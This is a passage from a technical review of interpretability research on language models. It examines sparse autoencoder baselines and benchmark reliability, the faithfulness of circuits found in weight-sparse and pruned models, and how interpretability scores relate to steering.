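No single baseline comes close to the fully trained SAEs on every measure, so the paper's conclusion that the baselines match them is too strong. The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing, but on editing it scores only slightly better than making no edit. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction and in 41 of 60 comparisons of probing and editing. In two of the three layers, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so similar scores there are weak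 evidence about either dictionary.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a latent can move partway towards a feature outside its permitted range. A latent held to a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the latent can learn a great deal even if, as Korznikov and colleagues calculate, an arbitrary feature has almost no chance of lying within any latent's range. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the similarity a latent can reach with a perpendicular feature to about 0.3. It lowered explained variation to 0.691, probing to 0.637 and editing to 0.681.

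Some scores also fail to test the decoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the decoder directions of a public Gemma SAE, so that each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction. The automated score stayed at 0.790 and the probing score hardly changed, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The automated score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The frozen decoder's good probing results therefore come from a trained encoder.

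A random encoder is the relevant control for these scores. When Chanin randomised the whole SAE and kept L0 the same, the automated score fell to 0.694. A judge that never predicted firing would score about 0.71 on this kind of test, so the descriptions of the random latents were probably close to useless. Probing accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.744, still well above guessing. With thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

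The two kinds of control give different results because one randomizes the language model and the other randomizes the SAE. An SAE trained on a random language model can still learn to detect words, whereas a random SAE on a trained model cannot learn anything. The automated score distinguishes trained SAEs from random ones fairly well, but it often fails to tell apart features the language model learned and features that only detect input words.

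### An audit of SAEBench

Chanin also audited six measures in SAEBench, the set of tests that Karvonen and colleagues assembled. For each measure, Chanin checked whether it gives the same result when repeated, whether it distinguishes between SAEs, whether its scores improve as SAEs train, and whether its results match the truth on synthetic data.

To test repeatability, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference in score between two SAEs, each scored once, that would be unlikely to come from variation between seeds alone.

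| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The figure for automated interpretability assumes a sample of 1,000 latents. Korznikov and colleagues used 200 latents and ran the test once, so the 0.02 gap they found between the trained and soft-frozen SAEs could easily be noise.

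The two tests that delete latents and measure the effect on classifiers, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed the audit. When Chanin deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, so a barely trained SAE scored better than a finished one. With the usual 10 latents deleted, the Spurious Correlation Removal score still fell during training for two of the four SAEs.

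This test assumes that training makes an SAE better, which might not hold for every property. The synthetic test avoids this assumption by comparing each measure with how closely an SAE's latents match known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from such features. With 10 latents deleted, Targeted Probe Perturbation had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the closeness of the match. Spurious Correlation Removal had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents deleted but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 deleted, a perfect dictionary scored lower on Spurious Correlation Removal than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

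These failures weaken part of the evidence on the best L0. In the sweep by Karvonen and colleagues, Targeted Probe Perturbation scores were highest at an L0 above 400, and Spurious Correlation Removal scores were highest at a moderate L0. Neither result is a good reason to choose a particular L0.

Probing did better, correlating with true quality at 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs had enough latents to represent at least partly. But its scores saturated with 16 latents. Almost every trained SAE then detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though some matched the true features much more closely than others.

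All of the measures were poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each and calculated 34 scores for them. Only seven scores reflected the choice of variant more than chance would predict. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from the larger probing test, one came from RAVEL, and none came from automated interpretability. The measures also ranked the four variants almost independently of one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for SAEs that differed more.

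The audit could not include the automated score in the synthetic test, because artificial features have no text for a judge to read. The score passed the repeatability test, but the audit provides no direct evidence that it tracks the true features.

### How the scoring procedure affects the score

Repeating a test with a new seed changes only some of the choices behind an automated score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the collection of text, the random draw of examples, the language model that writes the descriptions, and their wording. It also compared three SAE designs, using SAEs for Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B.

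Together, the choices of procedure caused more variation than the choice of SAE design on all four scores tested. For simulation, a score in which a judge predicts a latent's strength on every token, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation on Pythia, and SAE design for less than 7%. The largest share for design was 11%, for a score called detection on Apertus, where the choice of text accounted for 50%. These small shares don't prove that the scores are bad, because even an accurate score would show little difference between the three designs if they are about equally interpretable.

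The results for individual latents are stronger evidence of a problem. van der Ben and colleagues measured how far each latent kept its score when the procedure changed, using the intraclass correlation:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variation between latents, and the second term in the denominator is the variation in the same latent's score. A value near 1 means latents keep their scores, and values below 0.5 are usually considered poor. With new random draws of examples, all four scores had values at or below 0.35 on both models, and some values were slightly negative. The ten highest-scoring latents from one draw often overlapped with those from another about as much as expected by chance.

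This instability does not show up in the averages. Across four collections of text, the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Researchers can therefore compare averages more safely than they can pick out the "most interpretable" latents for a closer look.

Fuzzing was the least reliable of the four scoring methods. Rewording descriptions without changing their meaning reshuffled the fuzzing scores (ICC of about 0.25), while simulation and detection scores stayed stable (ICC of 0.82 or more). Heap and colleagues used fuzzing for their main results, but found the same overlap between trained and random models when they used detection.

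It is reasonable for scores to depend somewhat on the text, because a latent for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also changed between two general collections of web text, which differences in subject matter cannot easily explain. One proposed way to reduce the variation is to score latents without written descriptions, as in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*.

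### Scoring a description without reading it

A score is supposed to measure how much a description reveals about a latent. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that simple rules can do well on some standard tests without using the description or the text.

Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for latents of GPT-2 small. Its test passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the passages where the latent fires, its activation is strongest on the middle token. The marks therefore usually include the middle token in these passages, but almost never in passages where the latent is inactive. Chen's rule is to answer "yes" if the middle token is marked. On 500 random latents, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions and 0.5 for guessing.

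Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from code. A rule that uses only the number of marks depends less on this reconstruction and reached 0.969. The current version of Delphi, a widely used scoring program, has a different flaw. It always marks the same position in inactive passages, so a rule that checks this position reached 0.978. SAEBench gives its judge unmarked passages, so these rules can't be applied there.

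The judges may not have used the shortcut. When the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it, although there were only 16 such cases per model. Heap and colleagues' noise control also suggests that their judge didn't rely mainly on the marks, because a judge that did could have scored well on the control too.

Chen then compared Neuronpedia's passages with new ones, cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. One judge's average simulation score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the latents ranked similarly on both sets (correlation 0.73). The new passages were also longer and had a different mix of active and inactive examples, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. The level of a score therefore depends on the test's design, but Chen did not find that the shortcut changes which latents score best.

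On the new passages, the same judge scored 0.331 with the right descriptions but only 0.013 when Chen gave it descriptions of the wrong latents. This difference is good evidence that the right descriptions contain information about when the latents fire.

### Different dictionaries with similar scores

Even a score that depends on the description can be equally high for two different dictionaries. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose, who trained SAEs on the same data from different random seeds and found that the SAEs shared only about 30% of their latents.

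*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the full-data result at 5 million and closer at 25 million, and probing accuracy hardly depended on the amount of data. Automated interpretability scores showed no consistent trend, and some SAEs trained on less data scored higher than the full-data ones.

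The latents themselves changed much more. Ghosh and colleagues paired each SAE's latents one to one with those of the full-data SAE and counted close matches. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents matched closely after training on 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million. Someone who looked only at the scores might stop training at 5 million, with a dictionary that shares almost no latents with the one trained on 100 times as much data.

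More data would not necessarily solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same latents. One condition is that only one dictionary minimizes the training loss, ignoring the order of its latents. This condition fails if, for example, two features always occur together.

Disagreement between dictionaries may matter less than it appears from the raw percentages. According to the studies that Ghosh and colleagues review, SAEs with different latents still cover similar spaces of activations. The latents that change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction and fall into groups that together cover the same small subspace each time. Different SAEs may therefore learn the same subspaces but divide them into different latents.

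Two dictionaries can divide the same subspace into different latents, and a judge may describe both sets accurately. The automated score can't show which division the model uses, if it uses either. This is a problem for anyone who treats a single latent as a unit of the model's computation.

### What a good score can still establish

If a latent's automated score is high with its own description and much lower with a mismatched one, that is reasonable evidence that people or language models can tell from a short description when the latent fires. This supports the claim that the latent is easy to name. Comparing two SAEs' average scores is also informative if both SAEs went through the same procedure and the difference is larger than the noise.

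Showing that the language model learned the feature requires a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their restricted SAEs alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure separately. They don't include a randomised language model, which would show how much of the score comes from words in the input. Latents that respond consistently to many different words are more convincing evidence of learning than latents that detect one word.

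Baselines of this kind can't show what effect a latent has on the model. When Chanin shuffled the decoder, every latent had the wrong effect, but the automated score stayed the same. To find out whether the model uses a latent's direction, researchers have to change it and measure the effect on the output.

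## Small circuits and sparse weights tested for faithfulness

Circuit researchers disable most of a network to test whether the few remaining parts still produce some behaviour. The search for those parts usually rewards small size and correct outputs, so it can find a circuit that gives the right answers by a method the full model doesn't use. This can happen whether the circuit is built from transcoder latents or from the model's own neurons and weights.

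### Finding a circuit with a learned mask

One way to find a circuit is to give every node an on-off switch, called a mask, and train the masks while the weights stay fixed. Gao and colleagues use very small nodes. A node can be one neuron, one entry of an attention head's internal vectors, or one channel (a single entry of the residual stream) that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes.

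Switching a node off replaces its activation $x_i$ with its average $\mu_i$ over the training text. This is mean ablation:

$$\tilde{x}_i = s_i\,x_i + (1 - s_i)\,\mu_i$$

The switch $s_i$ is 1 if a trainable number $m_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts these numbers to lower

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \sum_i s_i$$

The second term counts the nodes that remain. Each node is either on for all prompts and tokens or off for all of them. Like L0, these on/off switches have no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Afterwards, Gao and colleagues adjust the number of nodes until the circuit only just meets a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

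Researchers then test whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the task. It is sufficient if the model still performs the task when they ablate everything else, and necessary if the model fails when they ablate only the circuit. Sufficiency is the weaker evidence because the search for the circuit has already optimised for it.

### Training with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues used this method on small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the share they kept as training went on, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited nonzero activations to about 1 in 4.

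They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string. Their main measure of interpretability was the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over tasks. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted the training text equally well. Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance, so by these tests the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

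Making the models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved their predictions and shrank their circuits. But these sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues also tested how much a node's exact activation strength matters, because a full explanation of a node has to cover how strongly it activates as well as when. They allowed each node only two values, roughly on and off, and measured how much worse the circuits became. The results were noisy, but the circuits of less sparse models, which have more nonzero weights, generally degraded less. A circuit with fewer edges may therefore have nodes whose exact activation strengths matter more, and counting edges doesn't measure this.

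### Two circuits read by hand

Because circuit size is only a proxy, the researchers also interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks that looked simple.

The first circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. One is positive for either kind of opening quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to attend from the final token to the opening quote rather than the text in between. It copies the second neuron's signal to the final token, and the sign of that signal determines the closing quote.

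The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges connected to its two neurons and two attention channels. The other 32 do something else or nothing important, so the explanation covers only what these neurons and channels do in this task. Some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the 9 edges sufficient and necessary for the task, which is accurate for the two ablation tests.

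The second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention channel detects open brackets. The head containing that channel attends evenly over the text, so it outputs the average of the channel's signal. A later head turns this average into a yes-or-no signal for whether the list is nested.

This mechanism should fail on long inputs, because the average falls as tokens without open brackets are added. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an open bracket and 0 for any other token. After 20 tokens, the average is 0.05 for a flat list with one open bracket and 0.10 for a nested list with two, so a threshold between those values separates the lists. After 80 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.025, and the model should mistake it for a flat one.

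The researchers found that the full, unpruned model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, and that its errors followed the strength of the averaged signal. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting a comment with an unmatched bracket before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

This is much better evidence of faithfulness than a low task loss, because the explanation predicted a surprising error on inputs not used in the search, and the original model made that error. It doesn't confirm every detail of the explanation, since any mechanism that averages over the text would have the same weakness.

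The published diagram, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is also simpler than what the search produced. The researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two nodes to compensate. They warn that this step can hide superposition if used carelessly. The channels in the diagram have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217.

### A replication with less reassuring results

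In early 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme replicated the work on models trained on simple English stories. He tested three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two people, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the question task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

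He then checked whether the circuits were faithful. In one test, he changed the first task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This rule is nonsense, and no language model would learn it from stories. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. The model already distinguishes male from female names, so the search presumably only had to find nodes whose combined output happened to favour the required words.

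Earlier researchers had gone further and found masks that made networks with random weights do well on image tasks. A search over enough parts can therefore create a mechanism that the original network did not use.

The replication also found differences between the pruned and original models. To match a pronoun to a name, the original model uses an attention head that attends to the name. Pruning removed the parts that direct this head's attention, so the head attended to every token equally. The pruned model could still match the pronoun because the search had kept only channels that respond to names and are nearly inactive on other tokens. Someone reading this circuit would not learn how the original model locates the name.

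Some nodes had different meanings in the pruned and original models, so a label that is accurate for the circuit can be wrong for the model it came from. In the two-person task, one node was negative for female names in the pruned model but positive for male names in the original. In the question task, another node identified questions only in the pruned model.

The clearest failure was on new inputs. A typical prompt for the two-person task is "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the right continuation is "him". The two people had different genders in every prompt used for the search, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The second rule fails whenever both people have the same gender.

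The full model was right 89% of the time on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. The researcher ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs met the target loss. Many of the circuits from those runs were wrong on nearly all same-gender prompts. Others generalised properly, so two runs with the same settings could lead to contradictory accounts of the same model.

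These results are about the search rather than the sparse models, and the researcher says little can be concluded from them about whether sparse training is worthwhile. But they do weaken the evidence for sparse training, because the 16-fold reduction came from the same kind of search.

### How normalisation helps a small circuit

Part of the problem comes from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before each block and before the output. In its simplest form, it divides the vector $h$ by its overall size:

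$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = \frac{h}{s(h)}$$

Ablating nodes usually makes $h$ smaller. The division then amplifies whatever remains.

Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 2, while everything else in the vector has a size of 10 in other directions. The vector's length is about 10.2, and rescaling divides by that length, so the right answer's share is about 0.20. Now keep only two of the 20 nodes, and suppose ablation shrinks everything else to 0.5. The two nodes add 0.2 to a vector whose length is now about 0.54, so their share is about 0.37. Two nodes therefore appear to contribute more than all 20 did. Dividing by the original length of 10.2 would have given them a share of about 0.02.

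To fix this, the researcher recorded the scale in the full model and used it in the pruned one. The circuits then needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. They also generalised better to same-gender pairs in his larger model, but worse in his smaller one. Amplification therefore explains some of the small circuits but not all of the unfaithful ones.

### What to put in place of the missing parts

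Gao and colleagues replaced ablated activations with their averages, while the replication set them to zero. The researcher switched to zero early on because it usually gave smaller circuits for the same loss. He later suspected that this was a mistake and that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 more nodes.

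The size of a circuit depends on the ablation method as well as the model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, replaced each part left out of the circuit with the constant that kept the loss lowest. Their circuits were smaller and had lower loss than those that earlier methods found in the same models.

Even with mean ablation, the search can produce a circuit that follows a consistent rule the model doesn't follow. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, trained masks on an image classifier with mean ablation and correct labels as the target. As a control, Zhang trained circuits to assign images of one class to an unrelated class. They succeeded on 92.9% of new images using 19% of the nodes. Circuits trained on random labels stayed near chance (52.5%), so the search cannot produce just any behaviour.

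Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, swaps in activations from other inputs. If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, any value the node takes on ordinary text should work, and if it treats two values as equivalent, they should be interchangeable. The paper's circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, even the requirement for irrelevant nodes was much harder to meet than mean ablation.

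Averaging over test inputs can also hide failures on particular inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) took three published language-model circuits and looked for the inputs on which each differed most from the full model. On those inputs, two of the three circuits did not behave like the model.

Readers of the replication suggested that the search ablate a random subset of the nodes outside the circuit each time, instead of all of them at once. Ablating them all lets errors cancel. If one node adds 5 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a small circuit can leave out both even though each matters. With random subsets, the search will sometimes remove only one of the two, and the answer will change.

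A stricter version lets an adversary choose the subset of excluded nodes that does the most damage. A circuit passes only if the excluded nodes are irrelevant in every combination the adversary tries. An unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the proposal makes it choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs. Searching for circuits that pass this test would probably produce larger ones. Nobody has yet shown whether sparse models would keep their advantage under this test.

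### Fewer weights but as many nodes

Training a sparse model from scratch takes a lot of compute. Zhang tested whether deleting weights from an existing model has the same benefits, using DeiT-III, a vision transformer that classifies images. The main pruning method deleted 70% or 90% of the weights, choosing those with the smallest product of weight and typical input. Brief retraining then restored some of the lost accuracy.

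Judging by their weights alone, the pruned models looked simpler. Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning they split more cleanly into groups with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Zhang compared this modularity with that of the same weights in shuffled positions, and the gap rose from 0.27 in the dense model to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%.

To compare what the models compute, Zhang found a circuit for each of 100 classes in every model, with three changes to the usual search. The search targeted the model's own decision instead of the correct label, so correcting the model's mistakes did not improve a circuit's score. LayerNorm could not divide by less than it did in the full model, which ruled out extra amplification. Zhang compared circuits only at equal fidelity, because a circuit can be smaller if it is allowed to disagree with its model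 more often.

Zhang measured fidelity with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the circuit and the model agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If a model assigns 20% of test images to some class, a circuit that always outputs "no" agrees with it 80% of the time, but its kappa is 0. Correcting for chance matters most for the 90%-sparse models, which recognise many classes poorly and so rarely predict them.

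At equal fidelity, the pruned models' circuits were slightly larger than the dense model's. The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes on average, and those of the four main pruned models contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. Retraining alone accounts for part of the difference. Circuits in a dense model retrained without pruning were 0.24 points larger than in the original, and those in a model pruned to 70% and retrained the same way were another 0.58 points larger.

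Counting weights gives the opposite impression:

| | Dense | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nodes in a circuit | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Share of remaining weights in a circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Same weights as a share of the dense model's total | 22.8% | about 7.3% | about 2.5% |

The last row multiplies a circuit's share of the surviving weights by the fraction that survive, 30% or 10%. By this measure, the pruned circuits have about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but only because pruning removed weights everywhere. They contain a slightly larger share of the remaining weights, and a person trying to understand them would face as many nodes as before.

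Zhang's results are better evidence that pruning did not shrink the circuits than that it enlarged them. The difference at 90% sparsity disappeared when Zhang replaced ablated nodes with activations from other images instead of averages. Without the limit on LayerNorm, or with fidelity measured by plain agreement, some pruned models' circuits were smaller than the dense model's, though never by more than the uncertainty. The order of the training images also affected the results. Circuits of one 90%-sparse model were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's when all images of the class came first, but only 1.5 points larger when the images were shuffled.

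Fifteen percent of the nodes is about 11,000, far too many for a person to read. Two searches with the same settings also produced circuits that shared only about 65% of all the nodes that appeared in either, so the size of a circuit is more reliable than its list of nodes.

Zhang's circuits did pass one demanding test of relevance. After pruning a model to 70% without retraining, Zhang restored some of the deleted weights and measured how far each class recovered. Restoring weights inside a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the damage. Restoring the same number of weights inside other classes' circuits, or between random nodes, reversed at most 42%. Pruning had reduced accuracy on "American alligator" from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights in its circuit brought it back to 92%. Zhang found the circuits before pruning the model, so they could not have been tailored to this test.

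Gao and colleagues measured circuits in edges, so the same question about counting applies to their result. If ten nodes feed ten others in a dense model, the circuit has 100 edges whether or not all of them matter. A sparse model lacks most of those edges, so some of the 16-fold reduction could come from the missing weights rather than from a simpler method. The replication counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two of three tasks, so the reduction is probably not just an effect of counting edges. However, the replication used zero ablation and, in its main comparison, did not prevent LayerNorm amplification, which weakens this evidence.

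### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also test sparse models without searching for circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero in an otherwise intact model and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then read the most affected passages and wrote a short Python function to predict where the weight matters. One function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

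To score a function $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except at the positions that $f$ picks out:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_0}$$

$L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss with the weight removed, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight kept only where $f$ applies. If these are 2.0000, 2.0004 and 2.0001, recovery is 0.75, so three quarters of the weight's effect on the loss occurs where $f$ applies.

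A function $f$ that applied everywhere would score perfectly on recovery, so the researchers also ran the reverse test, keeping the weight only where $f$ does not apply. They counted a weight as interpretable if recovery was at least 0.75, the reverse score was at most 0.25, and $f$ applied to at most half of all positions.

They tested four models: one from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense one from the replication, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense language model. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The strictest check requires a weight's average score to reliably meet the threshold over ten new text samples.

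| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports rates on new text of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The strictest check lowers all the rates but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. The two story models provide the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and training data.

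Measurement noise could explain part of the gap, because zeroing a weight affects a dense model less than a sparse one, and small effects are hard to measure. Only about half of the variation in Pythia's scores reflected real differences between weights, compared with 85–90% in the sparse models. But sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

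This evidence avoids the main weakness of the circuit searches because the model runs with all its other parts in place. A search has no missing nodes to exploit, and LayerNorm has little to amplify. The functions also had to work on text that the language model had not seen.

However, it covers less. A function describes when a weight matters but not what the weight does. At least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest check, though some may have roles that a short test on nearby tokens can't express, such as tracking whether a word refers to a person. Removing one weight at a time can also miss a weight if another part of the model compensates for its removal.

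Describing a neuron's input weights gives more detail than describing the neuron alone. One neuron in the Python model fires mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit ones. To learn how the model detects a number in this detail, a reader has to follow nine descriptions instead of one.

### Training sparse and making a trained model sparse

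Zhang proposes an explanation for why sparse training seemed to help and pruning did not. A model trained under a sparsity constraint can organise its computation to suit the constraint. Pruning removes weights after the model has organised its computation without that constraint, and the pruned model may keep the old organisation.

The explanation is plausible, but no experiment has isolated this difference. Gao and colleagues studied language models with as few as 0.1% of their weights nonzero, on tasks with two possible answers, while Zhang's image models kept 10% or 30% of their weights and sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The studies also measured circuits differently. Zhang suggests training the same vision model with sparse weights from the start, which would be a much fairer comparison.

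When the sparsity constraint is applied may matter less than whether training can reorganise the model around it. Draye and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary dense language models to switch off most of their attention edges, and then needed fewer attention heads to explain the models' behaviour. Zhang retrained only briefly and only to recover accuracy, with the set of deleted weights already fixed.

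Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, offer a way to get sparse parts from a dense model without pruning its connections. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ as the product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a new unit, which reads from a limited set of inputs and writes to a limited set of outputs. The method replaces the model's original units, whereas pruning keeps them. When Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in GPT-2 this way, they needed fewer edges to preserve a behaviour than with a transcoder that kept the model's predictions equally accurate.

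Part of this advantage comes from how edges are counted. The matrix that Yan and colleagues replaced in GPT-2 has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a unit with dense connections has 3,840 edges. At their main setting, a unit has about 1,500 on average. Ten sparse units would therefore have fewer than half the edges of ten dense ones, even if they were no easier to understand. Yan and colleagues also report needing fewer units than a transcoder, which the difference in edges per unit cannot explain.

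They then replaced every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 and compared the result with a sparse model trained from scratch using Gao and colleagues' recipe. Both had about 27 million nonzero weights and predicted text about equally well. On two of four tasks, the circuits were of broadly similar quality. On the other two, removing the circuits from the sparse-trained model hardly hurt its performance or even improved it, so they were not necessary for the task. This is only weak evidence that sparse training can produce unfaithful circuits, because about 32% of the sparse-trained model's weights were nonzero, which is hardly sparse by Gao and colleagues' standards, and the model may never have learned those two tasks well.

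A faithful circuit in a sparse-trained model describes only that model, and the models people use are dense. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate activations between them. In the sparse model, they changed the channel that records whether a string opened with a single or double quote. When they passed this change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. The researchers chose both channels by hand and call the results preliminary, so this is early evidence that the two models represent some of the same information, but it doesn't show that the models share a circuit.

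## Practical tasks that test whether sparse explanations help

If an SAE's latents help people understand a language model, people and programs that use them should do some tasks better than those that don't. Researchers have tested this by using latents to steer models, detect concepts, compare models and look for hidden faults. In all of these tests, it matters what the latents are compared with, because they can work and still do worse than a simpler tool.

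### Steering with latents

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activations as it writes:

$$x_{\text{steer}} = x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

Here $v_f$ is the direction of latent $f$, $m_f$ is a typical scale for it, such as its maximum activation, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. If a latent represents cake and the model uses it that way, steering with it should make the model mention cake.

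Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores also steer better. They used the same 90 SAEs as in their sweep of L0, which span three language models, five designs and six levels of L0. For each SAE, they steered with 100 latents on ten instructions, using five instructions to choose the strength and the other five to measure the result. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

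$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A low rating on any one of these lowers the whole score. For example, a fluent answer about cake that ignores the user's question scores 0.

The researchers then compared the two rankings of SAEs using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if the rankings order every pair of SAEs the same way and −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways. Across all 4,005 pairs, it was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

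Many latents have little effect on what a model writes, which could have weakened the link. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for influential latents by amplifying them one at a time and measuring the change in

$$-\ln p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplifying a latent raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the measure falls from 0.69 to 0.22. For each SAE, they tried several groups of latents with large changes in either direction and kept the group that steered best. Average steering scores for the three models rose from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40, still far below the maximum of 2. The agreement between interpretability and steering almost disappeared.

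| L0 of the SAEs | Agreement, all latents | Agreement, best-steering latents |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| About 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| All 90 SAEs | 0.30 | 0.08 |

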